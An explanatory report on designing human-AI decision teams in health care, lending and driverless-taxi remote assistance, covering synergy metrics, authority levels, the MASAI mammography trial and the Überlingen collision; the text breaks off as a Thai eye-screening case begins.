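# Making human-AI decision teams work in health care, finance and transport

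## What a human-AI decision team is and how to tell whether it works

A human-AI decision team is one or more people and an AI system whose combined work produces a decision, whoever has the final say. Hospitals use such teams to read scans, banks to grant credit, and transport operators to run self-driving vehicles. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), organisation theory and computer science all ask whether the people and the AI decide better together than either would alone. A more accurate model helps, but much also depends on things its developer does not control, such as who sees the output, how long that person has to consider it, and who is held responsible for mistakes.

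### Three teams

In a common arrangement for reading mammograms, software marks suspicious areas on the image and gives each a score. Only the radiologist sees the marks, and the radiologist decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. The patient suffers the consequences of a missed cancer or a needless biopsy, though a bad miss can also lead to a lawsuit against the radiologist or the hospital.

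A loan officer works with a credit model that uses an application and a credit history to estimate the chance that the borrower will default. The officer sees the estimate, and often a manager or a risk department does too, but the applicant usually hears only yes or no. The officer approves the loan, declines it or refers it to someone more senior, within limits that the bank sets. A default costs the bank money and damages the borrower's credit record. If the officer mistakenly refuses a loan, the applicant can lose a house or a business, and the bank may never discover the mistake.

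In driverless taxis the roles are reversed. The person advises, the software has the final say, and passengers and other road users bear the physical risk. When the software of a car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, meets something unusual, it can send a request to a person in a control centre, who looks at live video from the car's cameras and may suggest a lane or a path. The industry calls this remote assistance. Waymo's chief safety officer said the company's system "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task", according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance from Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Only a separate Event Response Team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about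 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, so nobody is watching most of the cars most of the time.

The official account of whether a person or an AI makes the decisions may be wrong. In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, opened an investigation of seven operators of self-driving cars. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant. A National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

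### Technology and work as one system

The idea that a machine and the work around it form a single system goes back to British coal mining. In *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951), Eric Trist, a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there, studied how mechanisation had affected miners. Before then, small groups were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Longwall working replaced them with a large workforce along one long face, where each man had one task and supervisors coordinated the work.

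Bamforth had also come across a counter-example, a new seam in South Yorkshire where the miners had gone back to self-managing groups while using more advanced methods. Absence there was low and output was high. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that the regional coal board stopped the research there and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper because it feared raising expectations elsewhere. That paper, the founding text of the field, therefore deals with the arrangement that went badly.

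*Alternative Work Organizations*, a later comparison of two coal faces by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, first published in 1963, gives better numbers. Both faces were in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with similar geology and the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men shared one pay packet equally and chose how to rotate through the tasks and shifts. After adjusting for differences in the coal and haulage, the researchers estimated that the conventional face produced 78% of its potential output and the composite face 95%. Men on the conventional face missed 20.0% of their shifts, compared with 8.2% on the composite face.

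Cuttermen on the conventional face were paid by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal behind for the next shift to dig out. The next shift was paid for this extra work, so it did not much mind either. About 32% of face time went on activities outside the production cycle, including 25% on work that one group had made for another. On the composite face the figure was below 1%.

This evidence comes from one pair of coal faces, and Trist and colleagues warned that it could establish the direction of the effect but not its size. They also compared two composite faces in the same pit, one of which had kept some conventional habits (men there tended to stick to one job). The more fully composite face did better by 2 to 3 percentage points on a measure of how completely the team extracted the coal, a small but persistent difference.

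At first Trist and his colleagues spoke of finding the best match between the social and technical parts of a work system. Fred Emery, working with them on a Norwegian project in the 1960s, recast this as *joint optimisation*, which means designing both parts together. The reason is that the best version of either part taken alone will generally not give the best whole. The performance of a work system can be written as P(t, s), where t is its technical design and s is its social design. A manager who first picks the technology that looks best when tested alone, t\*, and then fits the staff around it can reach at most the highest value of P(t\*, s) over all possible s. Choosing t and s together gives the highest value of P(t, s) over all possible t and s, which cannot be lower and may be a lot higher.

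That is mathematically trivial. The empirical claim is that the gap is big enough to justify the effort, and the coal figures support only part of it. They compare different ways of organising the work with more or less the same machines, and the change in organisation evidently helped a good deal. They do not show what the mine would have gained from different machines built to suit the composite teams.

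For the radiologist, the technical design includes the model and the score above which it marks an area. The social design includes how many scans the department expects in a morning, whether it pays by the scan, and who gives a second opinion. The two interact, because a sensitive setting that does well in the laboratory may produce more marks than anyone has time to check, in which case a stricter setting might find more cancers in practice. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, revised eight older socio-technical rules of thumb with AI in mind, and likewise concluded that software features cannot provide all the transparency people need. Colleagues also have to explain to one another how the system behaves, and a person may trust an AI system because someone reliable does.

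### Augmentation and synergy

To find out whether a team works, an organisation needs three scores on the same kind of cases: the people alone (H), the AI alone (A) and the team (T). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two comparisons:

- Augmentation = T − H
- Synergy = T − max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the better of the two solo scores

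Suppose radiologists working alone classify 80% of scans correctly, the AI alone 88%, and the radiologists with the AI 85%. Augmentation is 85 − 80 = 5 points, and synergy is 85 − 88 = −3 points. The AI has improved the radiologists' accuracy, but the hospital would classify more scans correctly by using the AI alone.

Adding a competent radiologist to an AI that is 88% accurate can lower accuracy to 85%. Out of every hundred cases, the AI gets 12 wrong. If the radiologist corrects 5 of those but replaces 8 correct answers with wrong ones, the team gets 88 + 5 − 8 = 85 right. The team beats the AI only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce, which depends on the person relying on the AI selectively.

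Two teams with the same solo averages can have very different room for improvement, depending on how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases. A perfect referee would pick the right answer whenever either of them has it. If the radiologist is wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, the referee scores 88%, the same as the AI alone, and synergy is impossible. If their errors are statistically independent, both are wrong in only 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of cases, and the referee scores 97.6%.

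Real experiments show both signs. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an earlier study that used one interface, one pool of participants and one level of AI accuracy on several tasks. Two of the tasks appear here with the invented radiology case, all in per cent correct or percentage points:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented radiology case | 80 | 88 | 85 | +5 | −3 |
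| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

The fake-review team has the largest augmentation in the table but the worst synergy, so it would look the most successful to anyone who saw only the augmentation column.

Which comparison matters depends on what the organisation is free to do. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the AI alone is not an option and augmentation is the sensible test. Where the choice is open, synergy is. Researchers have not been neutral between the two. Many experiments report the people and the team and leave out the AI, and when Vaccaro and colleagues tested their collection of 106 experiments for publication bias, they found signs of it for augmentation but not for synergy. The published gains over unaided people probably run somewhat high. (On average those experiments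 showed augmentation without synergy.)

Human and AI judgements can also be made independently and then merged by a statistical rule. Synergy is well documented for this method, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). It is much less clear when and why synergy arises if people see the AI's answer and then decide.

The formulas fit remote assistance badly. A driverless car that needs help and gets none may stop in the road, so there may be no meaningful score for the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that one side cannot perform alone. An operator can still compare its service with human taxi drivers, or compare different ways of organising the assistance. Hospitals and banks have less excuse for not testing the people and the AI separately as well as together. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate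 the systems they already have, and the MIT Sloan article suggests running randomised experiments on the people, the AI and the combination.

### Process measures and outcomes

A team's score can measure process or outcomes. Process measures describe how the work is done, such as reading errors, the time it takes to write a note, or how fast a remote assistant answers. Outcome measures track the results the work is meant to affect, such as illness and death, loan losses and refusals, and crashes. A team can do well on process measures while leaving outcomes unchanged or making them worse.

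A plain accuracy score treats all errors alike. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed cancer does as much harm as 50 needless recalls. Over 1,000 scans, one team makes 40 errors, all needless recalls, for a total harm of 40. Another team makes only 20 errors, but 5 are missed cancers and 15 are needless recalls, for a total harm of (5 × 50) + 15 = 265. The second team does more than six times as much harm, even though its accuracy is 98% and the first team's is 96%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in radiology and bail decisions, it can make sense to keep people involved even where the AI is more accurate on average, if those people prevent a few rare and very harmful errors. They suggest composite measures that weight each kind of error by its expected harm.

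What happens after the decision also matters. Finding a tumour helps only if treatment follows and works, and some tumours would never have made the patient ill. A doctor who saves an hour on notes may spend it on patients or on more notes. A bank that approves loans faster may just make bad loans faster. Similarly, the cuttermen did well when measured by the yard, but the coal face as a whole lagged behind.

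Organisations still rely on process measures because outcomes can be slow to appear or rare. A loan can take years to go bad. Crashes are rare enough that measuring their rate takes a great many miles. Waymo said in February 2026 that its cars were driving over four million miles a week. At that rate, an event that happens once in ten million miles would occur about every two and a half weeks, while an operator with a tenth of the mileage would wait about six months for one. Some outcomes can't be observed at all. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't fully score the decisions of either the loan officer or the model.

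So evaluators have to use process measures, and they should ask how each one is connected to an outcome. For remote assistance, that connection is currently weak. Senator Markey's office found that the delay between car and assistant varied across companies, and took this as a sign that each company was deciding for itself how much delay was dangerous.

### Teammate or tool

The word "team" is disputed. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report written mainly with military operations in mind, argues for designing AI systems as teammates. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, argues against it.

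Shneiderman worries that calling a machine a teammate will leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed" if designers can't deliver a perfect one. He prefers the terms supertools, tele-bots and active appliances, which make it clear that the machine serves human goals and that people stay in control. Designers can still make these machines helpful.

The committee conceded that current systems fell well short of what a good teammate needs. It favored the team metaphor partly because of this gap, since using the metaphor makes designers spell out those needs. It defined a team as members with separate roles who depend on one another to reach a common goal. By this definition, a search dog is a teammate even though it doesn't think like its handler or outrank anyone, while a soldier's map or helmet is not. The committee also argued that more capable machines need more coordination, which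 makes decades of research on human teams relevant. It expected a team to outperform its members only if people can predict what the AI will do, trust it to the right degree, decide accurately with its input, and control it in time.

The two sides hardly differ on control. The National Academies held that calling an AI system a teammate implies no loss of human control, and advised against human-like features because they mislead. The two sides still disagree about how the word "teammate" affects the people who build and use these systems, and the report's best example can support either view. In a study of crews controlling a remotely piloted aircraft, a synthetic teammate could communicate in restricted language but did not anticipate what the others needed to know. They had to ask, which caused delays, and then they picked up its habits until coordination broke down across the whole crew.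 The committee can argue that the designers needed better criteria for teamwork, while Shneiderman can argue that this is the disappointment he predicted.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) take the team metaphor further in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*. They argue that systems able to plan and act over many steps are more than tools, and that people who hesitate to accept them as team members leave much of the systems' ability unused. But they acknowledge that AI cannot be entirely responsible for decisions. That is a large concession for a hospital or a bank, and it weakens the comparison with a human colleague, who can be held responsible for mistakes.

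The committee's test gives different results for these examples. A credit score on a loan officer's screen is closer to the map, because the officer consults it but it does not depend on the officer. A driverless car and its remote assistant depend on each other within a single decision and under time pressure, so the National Academies' research on coordination is more useful to a robotaxi operator than to a lender. The term "decision team", meaning people and AI whose combined work produces a decision, covers both cases without settling whether the AI should be called a teammate.

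### What a "teaming" study has studied

Loose use of the word "team" causes serious problems when someone tries to combine the evidence. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human-AI teaming in full to see whether each contained what its title and abstract suggested. They removed 36 of the 74 papers that had looked like core empirical studies from that category. Some were background or theory, some helped explain a mechanism without observing the arrangement in question, and in eight the reviewers could not tell who had worked with whom. They also moved four of the 12 papers that had looked marginal into the core.

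Much of the trouble arises because "team" can mean either one person with an AI or several people with an AI. Of the 27 one-person studies in the audit, 14 used team-level words such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their results. Shi and colleagues contrast an experiment in which endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with AI support with one in which physicians and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive care teams. The endoscopy experiment is good evidence about how a doctor takes advice, but a hospital can learn little from it about how AI will affect communication on a ward.

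Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Most of the others reported only that an AI was present.

These counts cover 86 papers chosen because comparison errors seemed likely to matter in them, so they are not estimates for the whole literature. Pairs of coders agreed on the type of human arrangement in only 9 of 16 papers and 7 of 15 before a lead author settled the disagreements. This weakens confidence in any single label, though it supports the complaint that papers report these arrangements badly. Using language models to sort the papers did not help. Two runs with Claude Opus 5 and two with GPT-5.6 Sol used titles, abstracts and similar surface information. All four runs agreed on whether 53 of the papers belonged in the core, but 17 of those 53 classifications differed from the full-text reading.

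Before looking at the size of the effect, a reader of any trial in this field should find out how many people were involved, which of them saw the AI's output, who could overrule it, and whether the decisions had real consequences. Who sees the output can affect the decision. If a loan officer's manager also sees the model's estimate, next to the officer's decision, the officer has a reason to agree with the model regardless of whether it is right, which an officer who alone sees the estimate doesn't have.

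## Choosing which decisions go to people and which to AI

An AI system's role can range from giving advice to making the whole decision without human supervision. Hospitals, banks and transport operators mostly choose among five arrangements, each giving the AI more authority than the last.

### Five ways to divide authority

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. Loan officers who use a credit model usually work this way. The officer responsible for the decision looks at every case and can use information the model lacks, such as the reason for a missed payment. But the bank saves little labour, and its decisions improve only if officers can tell the model's good estimates from its bad ones.

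The AI can instead give a second opinion. A radiologist, for example, judges the scan before seeing the AI's marks. Because the radiologist reached that judgement without the AI's help, a disagreement is a useful sign that the case deserves another look. However, this process takes extra time. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a paper on AI support for clinicians, notes that second-opinion designs tend to save less effort and improve accuracy less than expected outside the laboratory.

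In triage, the AI sorts cases so that people give some more attention than others. A hospital might move scans with high risk scores to the top of the queue, or have one radiologist rather than two read those with low scores. This saves a lot of work where most cases are easy. The danger is that a serious case may get a low score and therefore the least human attention.

A bank can go further and let AI decide most cases, approving the clear applications and sending the borderline ones to an officer. Driverless cars that call for remote assistance work in a similar way. This focuses staff time on the cases where it is most likely to matter, but only if the AI can pick out the hard ones, because nobody reviews its mistakes in cases it classes as clear.

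Finally, the AI can decide alone. This is the fastest and cheapest arrangement, and no person can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The organisation learns of errors only afterwards, through audits or complaints.

### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a scale of AI authority to help decide how much evidence a developer must supply. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA defined authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, and set out six levels.

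At Level 1A the system helps the user take in or analyse information, and at Level 1B it helps the user choose what to do. The user has full authority at both. At Level 2A the system can carry out actions automatically, but the user directs it and can step in at any point. At Level 2B the system makes some decisions relatively independently, so the user has only partial authority. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the human pilot and can renegotiate them in ordinary language during the flight. At Level 3A the user can override the system only after an alert and only when safety requires it. For example, an operator supervising a fleet of drones could end one drone's flight. At Level 3B there is no user who can override the system.

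The meaning of "human-AI teaming" on this scale has shifted. The 2024 paper used the phrase for all of Level 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the guidance that extends it to Level 3. In a September summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) called Level 2 "human-AI cooperation or collaboration" and added a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background without any link to a decision. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the proposed issue, "human-AI teaming" now means only Level 2B, where the person and the system pursue a shared goal.

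The five arrangements match EASA's levels only roughly:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Closest EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Person | 1A or 1B |
| AI gives a second opinion | Person | 1B |
| AI sorts cases | Person decides the case, AI decides how much attention it gets | 1A if it only reorders the queue, otherwise 2 or 3 |
| AI decides, people take exceptions | AI in most cases | 2B if people can step in at any time, 3A if only after an alert |
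| AI decides alone | AI | 3B |

Sorting is the hardest task to classify. EASA puts organising incoming information at Level 1A, which fits software that only reorders a radiologist's queue. But if a low score automatically removes the second reader, the software has made a decision that nobody approved, and if it means that nobody looks at the scan, the software has decided the case alone. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, and it would be sensible for hospitals to do the same.

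The scale measures authority, and EASA grades danger separately. In 2024, EASA said it would not initially accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components, even if the system only advised.

### When people have the last word

Researchers have studied arrangements in which AI advises and a person decides far more than the others. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results measured in different units, they converted each one into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

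Average synergy was *g* = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Synergy was −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) where the AI was better and +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) where people were better.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Some algebra shows how demanding that judgement becomes as the AI improves. Take a yes-or-no decision that the AI gets right with probability A. Suppose the person overrides a fraction p of its wrong answers and a fraction q of its right ones. The team's accuracy is then

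T = A + (1 − A)p − Aq

and the team beats the AI only if p/q is greater than A/(1 − A). With an AI that is 73% accurate, the person must be at least 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 88% the ratio is 7.3, and at 97% it is 32. So a person whose judgement never changes can help a weak model and harm a strong one.

The individual results varied greatly, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular hospital or bank. It also mostly reflects one arrangement, because only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Those three had an average synergy of +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the effect is positive or negative.

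Newer evidence has not overturned the main finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found an average synergy of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) in experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier collection. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53. Before these results, the losses might have seemed to be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022–23.

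AI agents do nearly all the work for this new analysis, which they update as studies appear. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. Synergy was higher where people and AI divided the labour (p = 0.031), which is encouraging for anyone considering triage. However, the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they warn that the analysis cannot show cause.

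One counter-example is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people who worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. On questions the AI could not solve by itself, people also did better with its help than they had alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

The evidence in medicine is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits for human-AI teams, but usually on short-term task measures rather than patients' health. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

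In a randomised study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI separated sick from healthy patients better than 78% of them did, yet giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, this was because they gave it too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, proposed instead that the AI read the cases on which it is confident and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its output only when unsure.

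### Sorting scans in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested triage on a large scale. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although many countries are short of radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that the second reading finds only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. They also cite studies of the trial's AI version in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening were in the highest-scoring tenth of scans.

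These figures explain the appeal of sorting. Suppose the second reader's extra cancers are spread across the scores in the same way. Then second readings in the top tenth find one extra cancer in about 260 readings, while second readings of all the other scans find one in 16,000 to 20,000. (This is a rough guess, since cancers that the first reader misses may also tend to get lower AI scores.)

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

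Besides sorting the scans, the AI gave radiologists information as they read them. Radiologists saw the AI's score from the start, and on scans scoring 8 or more they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after first looking without them. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial tested these uses of AI together, so it cannot show how much of the result came from sorting.

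The saving in work follows almost directly from the design. If nine scans in ten get one reading and the tenth gets two, the average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per scan

instead of 2, a cut of 45%. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings for 53,043 women in the AI group and 109,692 for 52,872 in the control group. That is 1.15 and 2.07 readings per woman, and a 44% cut in the total. Both averages are slightly above the design figures partly because the trial also counted readings at consensus meetings, where two radiologists re-examine a difficult case together.

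Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with nearly equal rates of false alarms. To learn what they had missed, the researchers followed the women for at least two years and counted interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the result in January 2026:

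| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", 82 with AI compared with 93 without it. The trial did not prove a fall. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that test. This result, called non-inferiority, is valuable because the new method needs little more than half the readings.

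The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the AI group's was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. If that group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers would have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. Hernström and colleagues report that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. This is reassuring, but the trial did not measure deaths.

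MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can match or beat two radiologists without it. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows augmentation but cannot show synergy. All the scans were read at one centre and came from one make of mammography machine, so a hospital with other equipment would have to check that the AI's scores sort its own scans equally well.

### The case for letting the AI decide alone

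In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, 2026) that AI may soon do medicine's purely mental tasks better with no person involved. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors, they write, at questioning patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing standard treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect AI's advantage to grow as models improve and doctors lose practice. Once the AI is consistently better, a doctor who steps in to correct it will make care worse on average.

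Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists scored 15.9% on a subset of them. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care by doctors.

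The ethical argument is stronger. If a hospital knows that its doctors do more harm than good when they override the AI, letting them override it hurts patients for the sake of appearances.

Two of the paper's authors have a financial interest in the answer, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. They also concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that much of it measures steps in care rather than patients' health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. The trial is a good reason to be cautious about process measures, but it is no evidence that a doctor should stay involved, because the Kenyan clinicians were working with the AI.

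John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied more bluntly in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop." He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Patients' wishes matter, but they are not evidence of whether doctors or language models treat chest pain better. Four other replies are stronger.

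A model can outperform doctors on average and still do worse on unusual patients. Medical Economics notes that a few recent studies found doctors equal or superior to models on cases with atypical features. This is a good reason to send atypical cases to people, if the hospital can identify them in advance, but it does little to justify having people check the routine ones.

A person who is less accurate than the AI can still help if the two are wrong on different cases. A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that people and AI make different mistakes in diagnosis and that combining them gave the most accurate results, according to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. To benefit, an organisation needs to know whose answer to prefer on each case. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior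 decision-making* examines one method, which merges the two judgements and gives more weight to the more confident one. The method depends on people being more confident when they are right. Merging judgements is probably the best answer to Emanuel and his co-authors, because the experiments they rely on nearly always gave the person a veto. A hospital can use a doctor's judgement without giving the doctor the last word, though it still has to pay for the doctor's time.

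People may also have information that the AI lacks. In MASAI, the AI scored only the images, but radiologists could recall a woman because she had reported a lump, even if her scan looked unremarkable. This is a weaker reason to leave a decision to people when the organisation can record the missing information and give it to the model. It does not apply to a reviewer who has only the same information as the AI.

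The last reply is that AI can't be held accountable. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists among AI's weaknesses that it "cannot bear responsibility". The medical reference service epocrates notes that American payment rules have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability assume a human supervisor. These are real obstacles to letting AI treat patients alone today. But someone can answer for a system's results without approving each decision, as a bank's managers already do when software approves loans.

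Together, the replies support keeping people involved in particular kinds of cases and when they know something the AI does not. They give little support to giving people a general veto where the AI has proved better.

### When the person and the machine disagree

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations and noticed the danger late. With less than a minute left, he told the Tupolev to descend.

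Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system that follows fixed rules and is not AI in the modern sense. The units on two converging aircraft exchange signals so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend. Seconds after the controller spoke, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both planes descended and collided at about 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

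The planes would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Under TCAS, one plane would have climbed while the other descended. Under the controller, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet below the Boeing, which he had not told to change height. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions, and Germany's accident investigators found in 2004 that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

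In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, ruled that pilots must follow an order from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the order. Once a crew reports such an order, the controller may not try to change the plane's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

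TCAS takes priority over the controller here because it has up-to-date measurements, it coordinates both aircraft, and there is no time to talk. Its priority lasts for seconds and covers one task, after which the controller is in charge again. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre, so TCAS would have a low level of authority on a scale like EASA's, but the rule gives it much more.

Slower decisions allow other rules, and the choice has large effects. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each detect 80% of cancers and each wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, with independent errors. If the hospital recalls a woman whenever either flags her scan, it detects 96% of cancers but recalls 9.75% of healthy women. If both must flag the scan, it detects 64% and recalls 0.25%. The radiologist and the AI are the same in both cases. (Correlated errors would bring the two rules closer together.)

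A third option is to send disagreements to someone else. In MASAI, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting. This approach works when a decision can wait. Banks tend to give the officer a limited right to override the model. Whichever rule an organisation chooses, everyone who might receive conflicting instructions has to know it beforehand.

### A procedure for choosing

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends settling who is more competent at each task, who has information the other lacks, and how to handle disagreement, and warns against keeping a person "ceremonially" in the loop. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, add the time available and the number of people involved. With the evidence above, these questions suggest the following order of work:

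1. Define the decision, estimate the harm of each kind of error, and rule out any arrangement that the law forbids.
2. Score the people and the AI separately on the same local cases. Break the scores down by type of case, and count how often both are wrong together.
3. List the relevant information that only the people have, and find out whether the AI could receive it.
4. Choose the arrangement that fits the results.
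   - If people do better, let the AI advise or give a second opinion.
   - If each does better on cases that staff can identify in advance, use triage or let people take the exceptions.
   - If the AI does better overall but people make different mistakes, collect independent judgements and merge them.
   - If the AI does better on every type of case and people add no information, let it decide alone and audit a sample.
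5. Write the rule for disagreements, including what happens while one remains unresolved. If the decision takes seconds, name one authority that always wins.
6. Test the whole arrangement against the present way of working and, where possible, against the AI alone. Give the AI more authority only if the results justify it.

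## Fitting the AI into daily clinical work

Once a hospital has settled who makes a decision, it still has to get the AI's output to that person before they make it. A primary care doctor may have ten minutes to question and examine a patient, order tests, make a diagnosis, explain the treatment and write everything down. Advice about which tests to order helps if it appears before the patient goes to the laboratory, but is mostly a nuisance after that.

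The AI's advice should come quickly and take few extra steps to get. The software has to exchange data with the hospital's record system, or staff end up typing the same facts twice. It also has to work with the cameras, lighting and internet connection that the clinic has. And the clinician must be able to act on the advice, which may require a working laboratory, a drug in stock or a specialist with a free appointment.

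Researchers know much less about these conditions than about accuracy. Of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, only 11 were designed to examine implementation. The review also describes tasks that speed measurements tend to leave out, such as checking the AI's output, dealing with false alarms and explaining the system to patients.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results took up to ten weeks. Google had a deep-learning system that could read the photographs in minutes and, under controlled conditions, was about as accurate as a specialist.

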